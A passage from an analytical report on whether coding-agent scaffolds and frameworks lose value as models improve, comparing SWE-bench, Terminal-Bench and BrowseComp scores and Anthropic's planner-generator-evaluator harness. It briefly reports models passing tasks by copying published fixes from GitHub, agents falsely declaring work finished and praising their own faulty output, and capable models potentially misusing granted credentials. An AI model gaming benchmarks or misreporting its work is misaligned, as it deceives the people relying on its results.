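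In 2025, the SWE-agent team released a simpler agent, mini-SWE-agent, with about 100 lines of agent code. It runs a basic agent loop in which the model acts only through shell commands. It has no special commands for searching or editing because the model can do both with ordinary shell tools. According to the project's README, the team put a lot of emphasis on tools and special interfaces in 2024, but more capable models no longer need much of this.

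### The gap between the best and worst scaffolds

If better models need less help, the choice of scaffold should matter less over time. In the published SWE-bench Verified scores that Guo and colleagues collected, the range between scaffolds does narrow. The last two columns of the table give each range as the share of the weaker system's errors that the stronger one avoids, and as a difference in log-odds.

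| Underlying model | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap in points | Errors avoided | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% (SWE-agent) | 38.8% (Agentless) | 15.6 | 20% | 0.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% (SWE-agent) | 53.6% (PatchPilot) | 20.0 | 30% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | 73.2% (SWE-agent with tools) | 77.6% (OpenHands) | 4.4 | 16% | 0.24 |

PatchPilot is a structured repair workflow like Agentless, with extra steps for reproducing the bug and refining the patch. OpenHands lets the agent edit files, browse the web and run Python interactively.

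A ceiling effect alone would not produce these numbers. If the gap in log-odds had stayed at 0.83, the best score would have been about 86% when the weakest was 73.2%, but it was 77.6%. The share of errors avoided fell much less, though, and was only slightly higher for GPT-4o than for the Opus models.

The bigger problem is that the rows mix model versions. SWE-agent's 33.6% is listed with the date of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024, while Guo and colleagues say that entries in this group use the October version where one is specified. Without SWE-agent's entry, the scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet range only from 49.0% to 53.6%, a gap of 0.18 in log-odds, which is smaller than the gap for the Opus models. In the Opus row, the 73.2% belongs to Opus 4 and the 77.6% to its successor, Opus 4.5. On Opus 4.5 alone, OpenHands beat mini-SWE-agent by 0.8 points, or four issues.

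The original SWE-agent scored lowest in both of the older groups and is absent from the newest one, so part of the narrowing may have occurred because people stopped submitting the weakest scaffold. A fairer test is to compare the same two scaffolds across several models, which Guo and colleagues' figures make possible for mini-SWE-agent and a later SWE-agent with shell and editing tools. The first two rows are the "Tools" comparison from Hu and colleagues, and Opus 4 is the third model.

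| Underlying model | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent with tools | Gain in points | Errors removed | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | 10.4 | 22% | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 7.5 | 21% | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | 73.2% | 5.6 | 17% | 0.27 |

The gain shrinks on every measure. With Opus 4 it was between 54% and 78% of its size with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, depending on the measure. This is weak evidence that better models need the tools less, because a single score on 500 issues has a standard error of about two points, and Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 belong to the same generation.

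### Changing the model instead

Changing the model within a scaffold had a larger effect than changing the scaffold. SWE-agent with tools scored 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% with Opus 4. Mini-SWE-agent scored 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% with Opus 4.5, and 82.0% with Opus 4.7. The increases to Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 are each about 24 points, or a little over 1.0 in log-odds, more than the widest gap between scaffolds in the table of ranges.

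These figures also show roughly how long a scaffold's lead lasted. PatchPilot reached 53.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released four months after the October version of 3.5 Sonnet, scored 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent, nearly matching the more elaborate scaffold. SWE-agent with tools then reached 63.2% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude Sonnet 4, released three months later, scored 64.9% in mini-SWE-agent. Nobody could have made the first comparison at the time, because mini-SWE-agent did not exist when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. But a developer who had waited for the next model would have caught up within a few months.

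### What the scores leave uncontrolled

Most of these scores come from the teams that built the scaffolds, who chose their own settings. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of 13 coding agents, deliberately ran no benchmarks. It argues that scores mix the effect of the scaffold's design with those of the model, the prompts and incidental choices such as step limits and cost caps. The amount of reasoning a model may do is one such choice. Opus 4.5 scored 74.4% in mini-SWE-agent with medium reasoning and 76.8% with extended thinking, a difference three times as large as the one between mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands. AI companies make comparison harder by testing their models in scaffolds they don't publish, such as the Anthropic scaffold in which Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%. Because the companies' methods differ, Vals AI, which runs independent evaluations, used one minimal scaffold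 for every model. The SWE-bench team does the same on its "Bash Only" leaderboard.

SWE-bench's issues and their fixes are public, so a newer model's training data may include them. The model would then need little help from a scaffold to find the right file. That would shrink the scaffold's gain on SWE-bench without making the scaffold less useful on private code.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified to measure frontier models. In an audit, it found that these models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark.

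These faulty tests affect the log-odds calculation, which assumes that a perfect system would score 100%. If no system could solve those 82 problems honestly, the real maximum would be about 84%. The gap for the Opus models would then rise from 0.24 to 0.61, and the gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 0.83 to 0.98. The gain of SWE-agent with tools over mini-SWE-agent would be nearly constant, at 0.59 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.62 on Sonnet 4 and 0.51 on Opus 4. The true maximum is uncertain, since a faulty test may still accept some correct solutions and a model may remember the expected one. Still, a ceiling effect may explain most of the decline in the fairest comparison in the record.

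Scaffolds still produced large differences on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents complete jobs on a command line and models had more room to improve. Guo and colleagues found 20 models on its leaderboard with results from at least three scaffolds, and the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 13.6 points. Scores for Opus 4.6 ranged from 58.0% in Claude Code to 76.4% in Meta-Harness, and those for Gemini 3.1 Pro from 59.4% in Google's Gemini CLI to 80.2% in TongAgents. In log-odds these gaps are 0.85 and 1.02, at least as wide as any on SWE-bench Verified. The entries are public submissions with different budgets and prompts, and some teams have probably tuned their scaffolds to the benchmark. Even so, the SWE-bench Verified results don't justify concluding that scaffolds had stopped mattering for strong models in general.

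### SWE-bench Pro and its repair

SWE-bench Pro was meant to succeed SWE-bench Verified. Its 731 public tasks were harder, covered several programming languages, and often had reference solutions that spanned several files. OpenAI recommended it, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, reviewed all 731 tasks and repaired or retired 480 of them. The most common fault in the instructions was a missing requirement. One task asked the agent to list installed macOS applications and fall back to each application's folder name, but the hidden test expected that name without its ".app" ending. No system had solved the task before engineers added this detail to the instructions, and all five systems in the comparison solved it afterwards.

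Some systems also passed tasks by looking up the published fix. With internet access, a frontier model copied the fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it solved only 237 of those tasks once GitHub was blocked. A scaffold with web tools could therefore have shown a large gain on the original benchmark just by letting the model look up the answers.

Dan and colleagues used the repaired set of 642 tasks for one of the best-controlled comparisons of coding scaffolds. They ran each of three open-weight models in mini-SWE-agent and in Pi and OpenCode, two scaffolds with extra tools for reading, searching and editing. All nine combinations had the same time limit and no internet access.

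| Underlying model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The scaffold made little difference for the two stronger models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Both were near the ceiling, but the scaffold also made roughly as little difference on the 51 hardest tasks, where GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 in every scaffold and Kimi K3 solved between 41 and 45. Inkling, the weakest of the three, solved between 21 and 32. This fits the view that stronger models depend less on their scaffold. However, more tools did not reliably help Inkling, which did worse in Pi than with a bare shell.

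*SWE-Compass* (2025), which tested an earlier generation of models, also found that a scaffold's effect depended on the model. Of five models tested in both Claude Code and SWE-agent, two did better in Claude Code and three in SWE-agent. Qwen3-Coder-480B scored 27.2% in SWE-agent and 21.9% in Claude Code, while Claude Sonnet 4's scores differed by only 1.1 points.

A scaffold can also be useful if it reduces token use while leaving accuracy unchanged. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. Success rates don't show this difference, which matters to anyone who pays by the token.

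### The Confucius Code Agent

*Confucius Code Agent* (Wong, Qi and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Meta researchers, is the best-known evidence that a scaffold can outweigh a model upgrade. The paper's agent summarises its history when the context window fills up and keeps notes in a tree of files. Another agent repeatedly tested and revised the scaffold's tools and prompts. On the original SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 52.7% in this scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model from Anthropic's more expensive line, scored 52.0% in Anthropic's scaffold.

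Wong and colleagues conclude that a weaker model with a strong scaffold can beat a stronger model. But they took the Opus score from Anthropic's system card, the document published with the model, and did not run Anthropic's scaffold, so it is hard to verify their statement that all the methods shared identical environments for this comparison. The difference is only 0.7 points, about five tasks out of 731, on a benchmark that later turned out to have hundreds of defects. Opus 4.5 scored 54.3% in the Confucius scaffold, so the stronger model scored higher when both used the same scaffold.

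Wong and colleagues' comparison with SWE-agent is more informative because it covers two models in both scaffolds. But they ran only Confucius themselves and took the SWE-agent scores from published baselines.

| Underlying model | SWE-agent | Confucius Code Agent | Gain in points | Errors removed | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.7% | 45.5% | 2.8 | 5% | 0.11 |
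| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.6% | 52.7% | 9.1 | 16% | 0.37 |

The gain more than tripled with the newer model on every measure. This is a counterexample to the expectation that gains shrink, though it covers only one pair of models and compares new runs with published scores. Sonnet 4.5 may have been better at using the more complex tools. In SWE-agent, it scored less than a point higher than its predecessor, so the old interface may also have limited its score.

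The ablations suggest that gains from some components lasted longer than gains from others. On a set of 100 tasks, the summaries and notes raised Sonnet 4's score from 42.0% to 48.6%, but Sonnet 4.5's only from 51.0% to 51.6%. Replacing simple tools with the refined ones raised Sonnet 4.5's score from 44.0% to 51.0%, but Wong and colleagues did not run this comparison on Sonnet 4. A score on 100 tasks has a standard error of about five points, so these results are suggestive at best. They are consistent with the newer model handling long histories better by itself while still benefiting from a well-designed editor.

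The Confucius scaffold's lead over newer models was brief. With it, Sonnet 4 scored 74.6% on SWE-bench Verified, above the 70.6% that Sonnet 4.5 scored in mini-SWE-agent. Opus 4.5, already available when the paper appeared, scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent with extended thinking. By October 2026, Kimi K3 was solving 97.5% of the repaired SWE-bench Pro tasks in mini-SWE-agent, which is a bare scaffold. The repairs made some previously unsolvable tasks solvable, so that figure is not directly comparable with the Confucius scores, but the repairs can hardly account for the whole difference.

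### Thirty-five releases around one model

These comparisons all treat a scaffold as fixed, but developers of commercial coding agents change their scaffolds constantly. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, tested whether these changes add up to an improvement when the model stays the same. They ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's open-source coding agent, with the same copy of Qwen3-Next-80B. They tested each release twice on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of ten minutes per task.

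The share of tasks solved varied between 23% and 39% across releases, with no statistically significant trend, and one of the highest scores came from a very early release, v0.0.14. Average token use per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest ones. Newer releases sent longer standing instructions and tool descriptions, and took 18% more turns. These two increases compound because the scaffold resends the whole history at every turn.

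Some releases made the agent worse. In v0.1.5, developers rewrote the search tools and changed how the scaffold presented their output. Token use rose 52%, but the success rate stayed at 26%. In v0.5.0, they changed the code that translates the model's tool requests, and the success rate fell. The paper gives two scores for this release, 32.5% and 27%, so the size of the fall is unclear. The next release changed five lines of default sampling settings, among other changes, and the success rate rose to 34%.

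Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute such changes to the scaffold because the two runs of each task agreed 87.7% of the time, but that seems too confident. The best and worst of the 35 releases were 16 points apart. With this level of agreement and only 50 tasks, chance alone would be expected to produce a gap of about 10 points even if all the releases were identical. Some of the differences are probably real, but it is hard to be sure about any single release. The evidence that token use grew is much clearer.

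The developers' work may also have been useful even though the success rate stayed flat. They added features such as support for other languages and new output formats, which would not raise the score on a bug-fixing test. The study used only one model, and changes that did nothing for Qwen3-Next-80B might have helped a newer one. Still, the developers had no automatic way to tell whether their changes helped. Qwen Code had more than 300 automated tests, but none ran the agent on representative coding tasks or limited its token use. Every harmful change that Ben Sghaier and colleagues documented had passed these tests.

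## What Anthropic removed from its long-run coding scaffold when new Claude models arrived

Scores for whole scaffolds rarely show which part stopped being useful, or when. In *Harness design for long-running application development*, published by Anthropic, Rajasekaran (2026) describes one of the company's scaffolds, which builds complete web applications from a short prompt in runs that last for hours. He explains what each part was for and which parts he removed as Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and then Opus 4.6. He works at Anthropic, and his evidence is informal, since he describes only a few builds and judged the results mainly by trying the finished applications himself.

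### Resets for a model that stopped early

The work grew out of an earlier scaffold, which Anthropic described in *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*. Agents building a large application had failed in two ways. Some tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so the next session had to guess what had happened. Others started later in a project, saw that a lot already worked, and declared the job done. Anthropic therefore had the first session write a list of required features, more than 200 for a copy of the claude.ai website, and mark them all as failing. Each later session read a progress file, worked on one feature, and left notes for the next session.

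Claude Sonnet 4.5 also began wrapping up its work as it approached what it took to be the end of its context window, a behaviour that developers call "context anxiety". Rajasekaran reports that *compaction*, or summarising old text so that the same session can continue, was not enough because the model could still rush to finish. The scaffold instead used *context resets*, which clear the context window and start a new session from a written handover describing the state of the work and the next steps. Resets made each run slower and more expensive, and they only worked if the handover contained everything the next session needed.

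Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, saw the same behaviour. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that it was near its context limit, even with plenty of room left. Cognition found two simpler fixes. One was to put reminders at both the beginning and the end of the prompt. The other was to turn on a million-token context window but use only 200,000 tokens of it, after which the model behaved normally.

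Opus 4.5 came out about two months after Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that when the company's engineers ran the same scaffold on Opus 4.5, the model no longer stopped early and the resets had become "dead weight". Rajasekaran says more cautiously that Opus 4.5 "largely" removed early stopping. He dropped the resets and ran each agent as one continuous session with compaction.

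None of these accounts gives scores for Opus 4.5 with and without resets, so it is unclear whether the resets were merely redundant or made the results worse. The accounts also disagree about the timing. Prabaker and Wilson, two of Rajasekaran's colleagues, describe the same project in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (2026), where Prabaker says that Opus 4.5 had context anxiety and that it disappeared with Opus 4.6. Anthropic's other accounts agree with Rajasekaran's on the timing, but they probably repeat a single observation. One of them, *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), uses the story to promote a hosted scaffold that Anthropic sells.

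The resets fit the bitter-lesson argument only loosely, although people often cite them as a part of the scaffold that expired because models improved. Sonnet 4.5 was the first model Cognition's engineers had seen that was aware of its own context window. The weakness seems to have appeared with that model and disappeared with the next, so the resets worked around a quirk of Sonnet 4.5 rather than a long-standing limit that training gradually overcame. If new models can introduce weaknesses as well as remove them, developers will sometimes have to add parts after an upgrade.

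### Planner, generator and evaluator

The version Rajasekaran built for Opus 4.5 had three agents with separate roles. The table shows the purpose of each part of the design and what he did with it.

| Part | Weakness it offset | With Opus 4.5 | With Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Sonnet 4.5 finished early near its context limit | Removed | Not used |
| Sprints | Models lost coherence during long builds | Kept | Removed |
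| Planner | From a short prompt, the generator built too little | Kept | Kept |
| Evaluator | Models approved their own faulty work | Graded every sprint | Graded the whole build |

The planner expands a prompt of one to four sentences into a product specification. Rajasekaran told it to leave out detailed technical decisions, since an early mistake would spread through everything built on it. The generator writes the application in *sprints*, one feature at a time. Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator exchange files until they agree on what counts as finished. Afterward, the evaluator tests the running application with Playwright, a browser-control tool, and grades the result on four criteria. If any grade falls below its threshold, the sprint fails and the generator gets a list of faults to fix.

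Rajasekaran separated the evaluator from the generator because models tended to praise their own work even when it was obviously mediocre. The separate evaluator was also too lenient at first. It would find a real fault, dismiss it as minor, and approve the work. Over several rounds, he read its logs for judgements he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions. He found it much easier to make the evaluator stricter than to make the generator critical of its own work.

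Rajasekaran compared the full scaffold with a single agent, both using Opus 4.5, by asking each for a program for making retro video games. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9. Its application looked plausible, but the characters in the game did not respond to the controls. The full scaffold took six hours and cost $200. It planned 16 features over ten sprints and produced a game that he could play, although his character overlapped with a platform and he got stuck behind a wall. During the build, the evaluator caught faults such as a fill tool that placed tiles only at the two ends of a drag.

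The difference between a broken game and a playable one is clear, but the comparison covers only one run of each kind, and the two runs had very different budgets. For $200, Rajasekaran could have run the single agent 22 times and kept the best result, or told it to keep testing and repairing its first attempt, so some of the improvement may not have come from dividing the work into roles.

### What Opus 4.6 made removable

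Rajasekaran wanted a cheaper scaffold. He argues that every component is based on an assumption about what the model cannot do alone, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. He first cut many parts at once and tried some new ideas, but the result did not perform as well as the original, and he could not tell which parts mattered. He then removed one part at a time.

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during this work. With the new model, Anthropic removed the sprints and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. It kept the planner because, without one, the generator started building before specifying the work and produced an application with fewer features.

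He tested the simpler scaffold by having it build a browser program for composing, recording and mixing music. In its first stretch of building, the generator worked coherently for over two hours without sprints.

| Stage with Opus 4.6 | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 min | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 h 7 min | $71.08 |
| Two further builds after feedback | 1 h 13 min | $42.77 |
| Three evaluations | 25 min | $10.39 |
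| Total | 3 h 50 min | $124.70 |

The planner cost almost nothing, so even a small benefit would justify it. The evaluations made up only 8% of the cost, but they led to the second and third builds. The evaluations and those two builds together cost $53.16, or 43% of the total.

The two runs produced different applications, as the write-up of Prabaker and Wilson's talk points out, so the fall from $200 to about $125 doesn't measure the saving from removing sprints. Rajasekaran also reports no single-agent run with Opus 4.6, so nobody can calculate the scaffold gain on the newer model or how much of the old gain remained.

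He also doesn't report testing Opus 4.5 with only the sprints removed. He writes that Opus 4.5 needed them, which is plausible, since *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes Opus 4.5 failing to build a good web application from a short prompt even with compaction. But that older set-up had no separate evaluator, and Opus 4.5 might have managed without sprints once it had one. To show that the new model made the sprints redundant, he would have needed to run both models with and without them on the same task.

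### When the evaluator was worth its cost

Rajasekaran found that the evaluator's usefulness with Opus 4.6 depended on the difficulty of the task. His builds with Opus 4.5 were at the limit of what the generator could do alone, and the evaluator found significant faults throughout. Opus 4.6 could do more of the same work reliably, which made the evaluator unnecessary for those parts, though it still helped with the parts that remained difficult.

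The generator built a music program that looked finished but lacked functions the specification required. In the first round, the evaluator reported that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels. In the second round, it found that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound.

An evaluator can also fail because a task is too hard for it. In the game maker, it missed bugs in deeply nested features. In the music program, it could operate the controls but could not hear the result, and Prabaker and Wilson judged the music poor. The evaluator seems most useful on tasks where the generator makes mistakes that the evaluator can detect and the generator can then fix. A better model can do the easiest of these tasks without an evaluator, but it may also make the evaluator useful on harder ones.

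By July 2026, Anthropic's advice had changed again. *Prompting Claude Opus 5* describes a model that checks its own work unprompted and finishes tasks without leaving placeholders. Anthropic tells developers to remove instructions to verify, and separate verification steps in older scaffolds, because they waste tokens without improving quality. The model now seems to do the evaluator's main job itself, although the guide gives no scores.

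But the same guide says Opus 5 works well when one agent writes and another verifies. In its July advice on Claude Code, Anthropic also still suggested using verifier agents to grade work against a rubric, a written list of what the user considers good. One possible explanation is that the evaluator both looked for faults and applied the user's standards. A better model can find faults on its own, but someone still has to tell it what the standards are.

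Rajasekaran's experiments with web page design support this distinction. He gave the generator and the evaluator the same four criteria, weighted towards originality and overall design, and showed the evaluator graded examples that matched his taste. Even the first page, made before any feedback, was noticeably better than a page made without the criteria. So some of the benefit came from telling the generator what he wanted, and that benefit should remain even when a second agent is no longer needed.

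### Search tools that helped stronger models more

The parts Rajasekaran removed made decisions for the model, such as when to start a new session and which feature to build next. Other parts give the model a capability and let it decide how to use it. Results in Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) suggest that some of these parts become more useful as models improve.

Anthropic gave three models the same compaction set-up on BrowseComp, which tests whether an agent can find information that is deliberately hard to locate on the web. Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however large its compaction budget was, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%.

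This is probably because the model writes the summary. Compaction gives the model room to continue, but a search benefits only if the summary keeps the useful leads and records which ones failed. Cognition's experience with Sonnet 4.5 fits this explanation. Its engineers tried dropping some of Devin's memory system and relying on the notes the model wrote unprompted. Performance fell because the notes left out important details.

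However, these scores don't isolate the gain from compaction. Opus 4.6 is probably better than Sonnet 4.5 at web search in general, and Anthropic's account doesn't include scores for either Opus model without compaction. There is some evidence that compaction became more useful, though not of how much. A larger budget didn't raise Sonnet 4.5's score, while Anthropic says that Opus 4.5 "scaled" to its score.

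The evidence on filtering is better because it includes a baseline. An ordinary search tool puts whole web pages into the model's context, most of them irrelevant. With *dynamic filtering*, the model writes code to extract the relevant parts, and only the code's output enters the context. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) compares two models on BrowseComp and DeepsearchQA. DeepsearchQA requires the agent to find every correct answer to a question, and its F1 score penalises both wrong and missing answers.

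| Test | Model | Without filtering | With filtering | Gain in points | Share of shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 46.6% | 13.3 | 20% |
| BrowseComp | Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 61.6% | 16.3 | 30% |
| DeepsearchQA | Sonnet 4.6 | 52.6% | 59.4% | 6.8 | 14% |
| DeepsearchQA | Opus 4.6 | 69.8% | 77.3% | 7.5 | 25% |

Opus 4.6, the stronger model, gained more on both tests, both in points and as a share of the distance to a perfect score. On BrowseComp it also gained more in log-odds, 0.66 against 0.56. A part that only compensated for weakness would be expected to help the stronger model less. Writing a good filter requires the model to program well and to identify what it needs to find, and a stronger model does both better.

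But Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 belong to the same generation, so the comparison shows how the gain varies with ability and not how it changed over time. Filtering also had different effects on cost. It reduced input tokens by 24% on average, but after weighting tokens by price, usage fell for Sonnet 4.6 and rose for Opus 4.6. (The 61.6% and the 84% come from different set-ups. Anthropic ran the filtering test with no other tools enabled.)

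Anthropic reports a similar pattern with a folder for the model's own notes. While playing a Pokémon game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet filled 31 files in 14,000 steps, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was still in the second town. In the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had written ten organised files, including lessons from its own failures, and had won three gym badges. Opus 4.6 took better notes, but neither model played without the folder, so the example doesn't show how much the notes helped. Weaker models can also benefit from such a folder, which raised Sonnet 4.5's score on BrowseComp-Plus, a related test, from 60.4% to 67.2%.

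Security measures are an exception to Rajasekaran's rule that scaffold parts become unnecessary as models improve. A developer might give an agent a password with narrow permissions, assuming it can't do much harm with them. A more capable model could find more ways to misuse the same permissions, which would make stronger protection necessary. *Scaling Managed Agents* gives this as a reason for storing credentials where code written by the model cannot reach them.

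### Whether useful designs move to harder tasks

Rajasekaran concludes that the range of interesting scaffold designs "doesn't shrink as models improve" but moves. A better model makes some parts of a scaffold unnecessary, but it also makes harder projects possible, and other scaffolds can help with those.

The claim covers two situations. In one, the same part keeps its value because the developer applies it to harder work. On Opus 4.6, the evaluator was no longer needed for routine features but still caught missing functions in the music program. In the other, the old part is no longer useful and the developer has to invent a new one. Rajasekaran added instructions for building AI agents into the applications, for example, because the subject was recent and Claude's training data contained little about it. Those instructions may also become redundant once newer training data covers the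 subject. Opus 5 created another need because it hands work to subagents more readily than earlier models, and Anthropic advises developers to limit this when cost matters.

The evidence for the first situation is thin. The evaluator found real faults in the music program, but there was no single-agent run for comparison, so we can't tell how much worse the program would have been without the evaluator. Rajasekaran also didn't build it with Opus 4.5, so it isn't clear that the project was beyond the older model. His claim fits the BrowseComp results and Claude Code's growing advantage with newer models on CORE-Bench, a test involving scientific code, but those results concern different scaffolds.

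It also matters how many people have such harder tasks. Wilson says the full planner, generator and evaluator design mainly suits new applications, unless a team tests and customises it heavily for an existing one. Prabaker named no internal production tool that Anthropic had built with it from start to finish, although he said teams had reused parts of it. A company with a routine daily job may find that the next model does it without a scaffold, even if someone else can use that scaffold for more ambitious work.

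## Auto-GPT, LangChain and Manus: agent frameworks abandoned or rebuilt

People who expect scaffolds to expire can point to well-known agent frameworks that their developers abandoned or rebuilt. A *framework* is a reusable library for building scaffolds, or a ready-made scaffold that other people can adapt. Newer models may be able to do what a framework did without it, but developers also drop frameworks because a model provider now offers the same feature, the design was poor from the start, maintenance costs too much, or a different product is easier to sell.

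Developers may abandon a framework even if it still improves performance, so its abandonment alone doesn't show that the gain has disappeared. The developers of Auto-GPT, LangChain and Manus explained their changes in public posts but didn't test the same scaffold on older and newer models. Readers therefore have to infer the causes from dates and from what each project built next.

### Auto-GPT and the loop that outlived it

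Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023, according to Belcic's *What is AutoGPT?*. OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier that month. The user typed a goal, and the program had the model split it into subtasks and work through them. AutoGPT's *Introduction* (the project later dropped the hyphen) describes the idea as letting a model "decide what to do over and over". This is the ReAct loop applied to almost anything a person can do on a computer.

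The project became famous quickly, but the agent was unreliable, and users had to approve every action. The documentation promises an agent that can "execute any task for you" and adds in a footnote that "it isn't quite there yet". LangChain co-founder Harrison Chase said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Context Engineering Our Way to Long-Horizon Agents* that neither the models nor the scaffolds around them were good enough. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show how much each contributed to the failure.

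Some evidence suggests that Auto-GPT's design caused trouble. In April 2023, Shorten and Hwang described in *Giving Auto-GPT Long-Term Memory with Weaviate* how to connect the agent to a database that finds stored text by its meaning. By 5 June they had added a note that Auto-GPT had temporarily removed support for such databases while its developers reorganised the code. Pwuts later wrote in *AutoGPT Roadmap* that researchers had developed various new agent designs since the release, but that few had reached even a prototype in AutoGPT "due to integration complexities".

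In September 2024 AutoGPT's developers moved the original agent to a folder called "classic" and launched a different product. Richards (2024), in *Introducing the AutoGPT Platform*, described it as a low-code tool in which users connect blocks, such as an email account, a condition or a call to a language model, into a workflow. He promised "reliable and predictable task execution" through specific constraints. The project's README now describes the original agent as an unsupported experiment that "has concluded its initial research phase".

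Absorption is a poor explanation for this change. If newer models had taken over the scaffold's job, the developers could have simplified the scaffold and given the model more freedom. Instead, they let users fix the steps in advance. Business reasons may have mattered too. The company had raised seed funding in 2023, according to Redpoint's *AutoGPT*, and Richards announced a licence that forbids using the new platform in competing products. But he didn't explain why the company dropped the old agent, so it's unclear whether unreliability, the state of the code or the need for revenue mattered most.

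The loop later came back into use. Chase says his team noticed around mid-2025 that Claude Code, Deep Research and Manus were all becoming popular, and that all three just ran a model in a loop. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, says Claude Code returns control of the loop to the model, and that its creators designed it for the next model's abilities. Even AutoGPT now seems to rely on a model provider's loop for part of its product. Its April 2026 release notes include an upgrade of Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, which packages the loop from Claude Code.

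Letting a model choose its own steps worked poorly in Auto-GPT in 2023. The approach seems to have become more useful as models improved, though better tools and context handling also contributed. AutoGPT's website now offers "a team of AI experts" that users can ask to do a job, and keeps the visual workflow builder for people who want precise control.

### LangChain's old chains

A *chain* is a fixed sequence of steps in which a program fills in a prompt, calls the model, and passes the output to the next prompt or tool. In *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain*, Chase (2025) recalls publishing the first version, roughly 800 lines of Python, in autumn 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. It let developers set up common jobs, such as answering questions from a database, in five lines of code. In the podcast interview, he says people built chains because the models of the time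 took in and returned text and had not been trained to use tools, so hardly anything more complicated than a chain was possible.

Model developers then trained their models in *tool calling*, which means producing a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs. Earlier scaffolds had to ask for a particular text format, extract the request from the reply, and handle formatting errors. Chase says the first models trained this way could decide what to do at one point in a job but not manage the whole job, so developers still wrote the branches and loops around them.

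In the summer of 2023, LangChain's users began to complain about its hidden prompts, its growing size, and updates that broke their programs. The team could fix those problems, but users also wanted more control, which Chase found harder to provide. The high-level functions that made LangChain easy to start with were hard to adapt for real products. His team began work on LangGraph that summer and released it in early 2024. LangGraph has no hidden prompts, and developers can lay out an agent's steps as they like. It also saves the agent's state, so a job can continue after a server restarts, and it can pause a job until a person approves the next action.

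In October 2025 the company rebuilt LangChain itself. Runkle (2025), in *LangChain and LangGraph Agent Frameworks Reach v1.0 Milestones*, acknowledged that the framework's abstractions had sometimes been "too heavy". The new version centres on a function that runs the basic agent loop on LangGraph and lets developers insert their own code into it. The company moved much of the old material into a separate package called langchain-classic. According to LangChain's *Chains*, that package will receive security maintenance only until December 2026.

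The contents of langchain-classic probably ended up there for different reasons:

- The old chains include LLMChain, which fills in a template and calls the model. LangGraph and the new agent loop can do the same work with fewer layers of code, and a stronger model may no longer need the fixed sequence.
- Some of the output parsers repair malformed replies from a model. These are the best candidates for absorption or replacement by a provider's feature, since newer models make such errors less often and LangChain 1.0 can use the structured output that providers build in.
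- The retrievers find relevant documents for the model to read. Better models still need a company's documents, so the company presumably moved these to make the main package smaller.

Chase gives two explanations for the overall change. In his written history he emphasises the lack of control, which users complained about before models could run long jobs by themselves. That suggests the design was a problem before newer models made it unnecessary. In the interview he says the simple loop became practical because models got good enough. Both can be true, since users wanted to escape the old chains in 2023, but a bare loop was not yet a good replacement for many jobs. Neither explanation includes a measure of how much a chain improved results in 2022 or would improve them now.

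LangChain did not rebuild for lack of business. Chase reported 80 million downloads a month and announced $125 million in new funding on the day he wrote about the rebuild. LangGraph lasted much better than the chains. Its version 1.0 remained fully compatible with earlier code, and the only notable change was to retire a module of ready-made agents. The longer-lived parts mostly save state, connect to different models and let people intervene, which is as necessary with a more capable model as with a weak one.

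Some of the old structure also moved instead of disappearing. Chase says developers used to write task-specific steps into LangGraph and now put the same complexity into tools and plain-language instructions. Counting lines of framework code would therefore overstate how much scaffolding developers have removed.

### Manus and its four rebuilds

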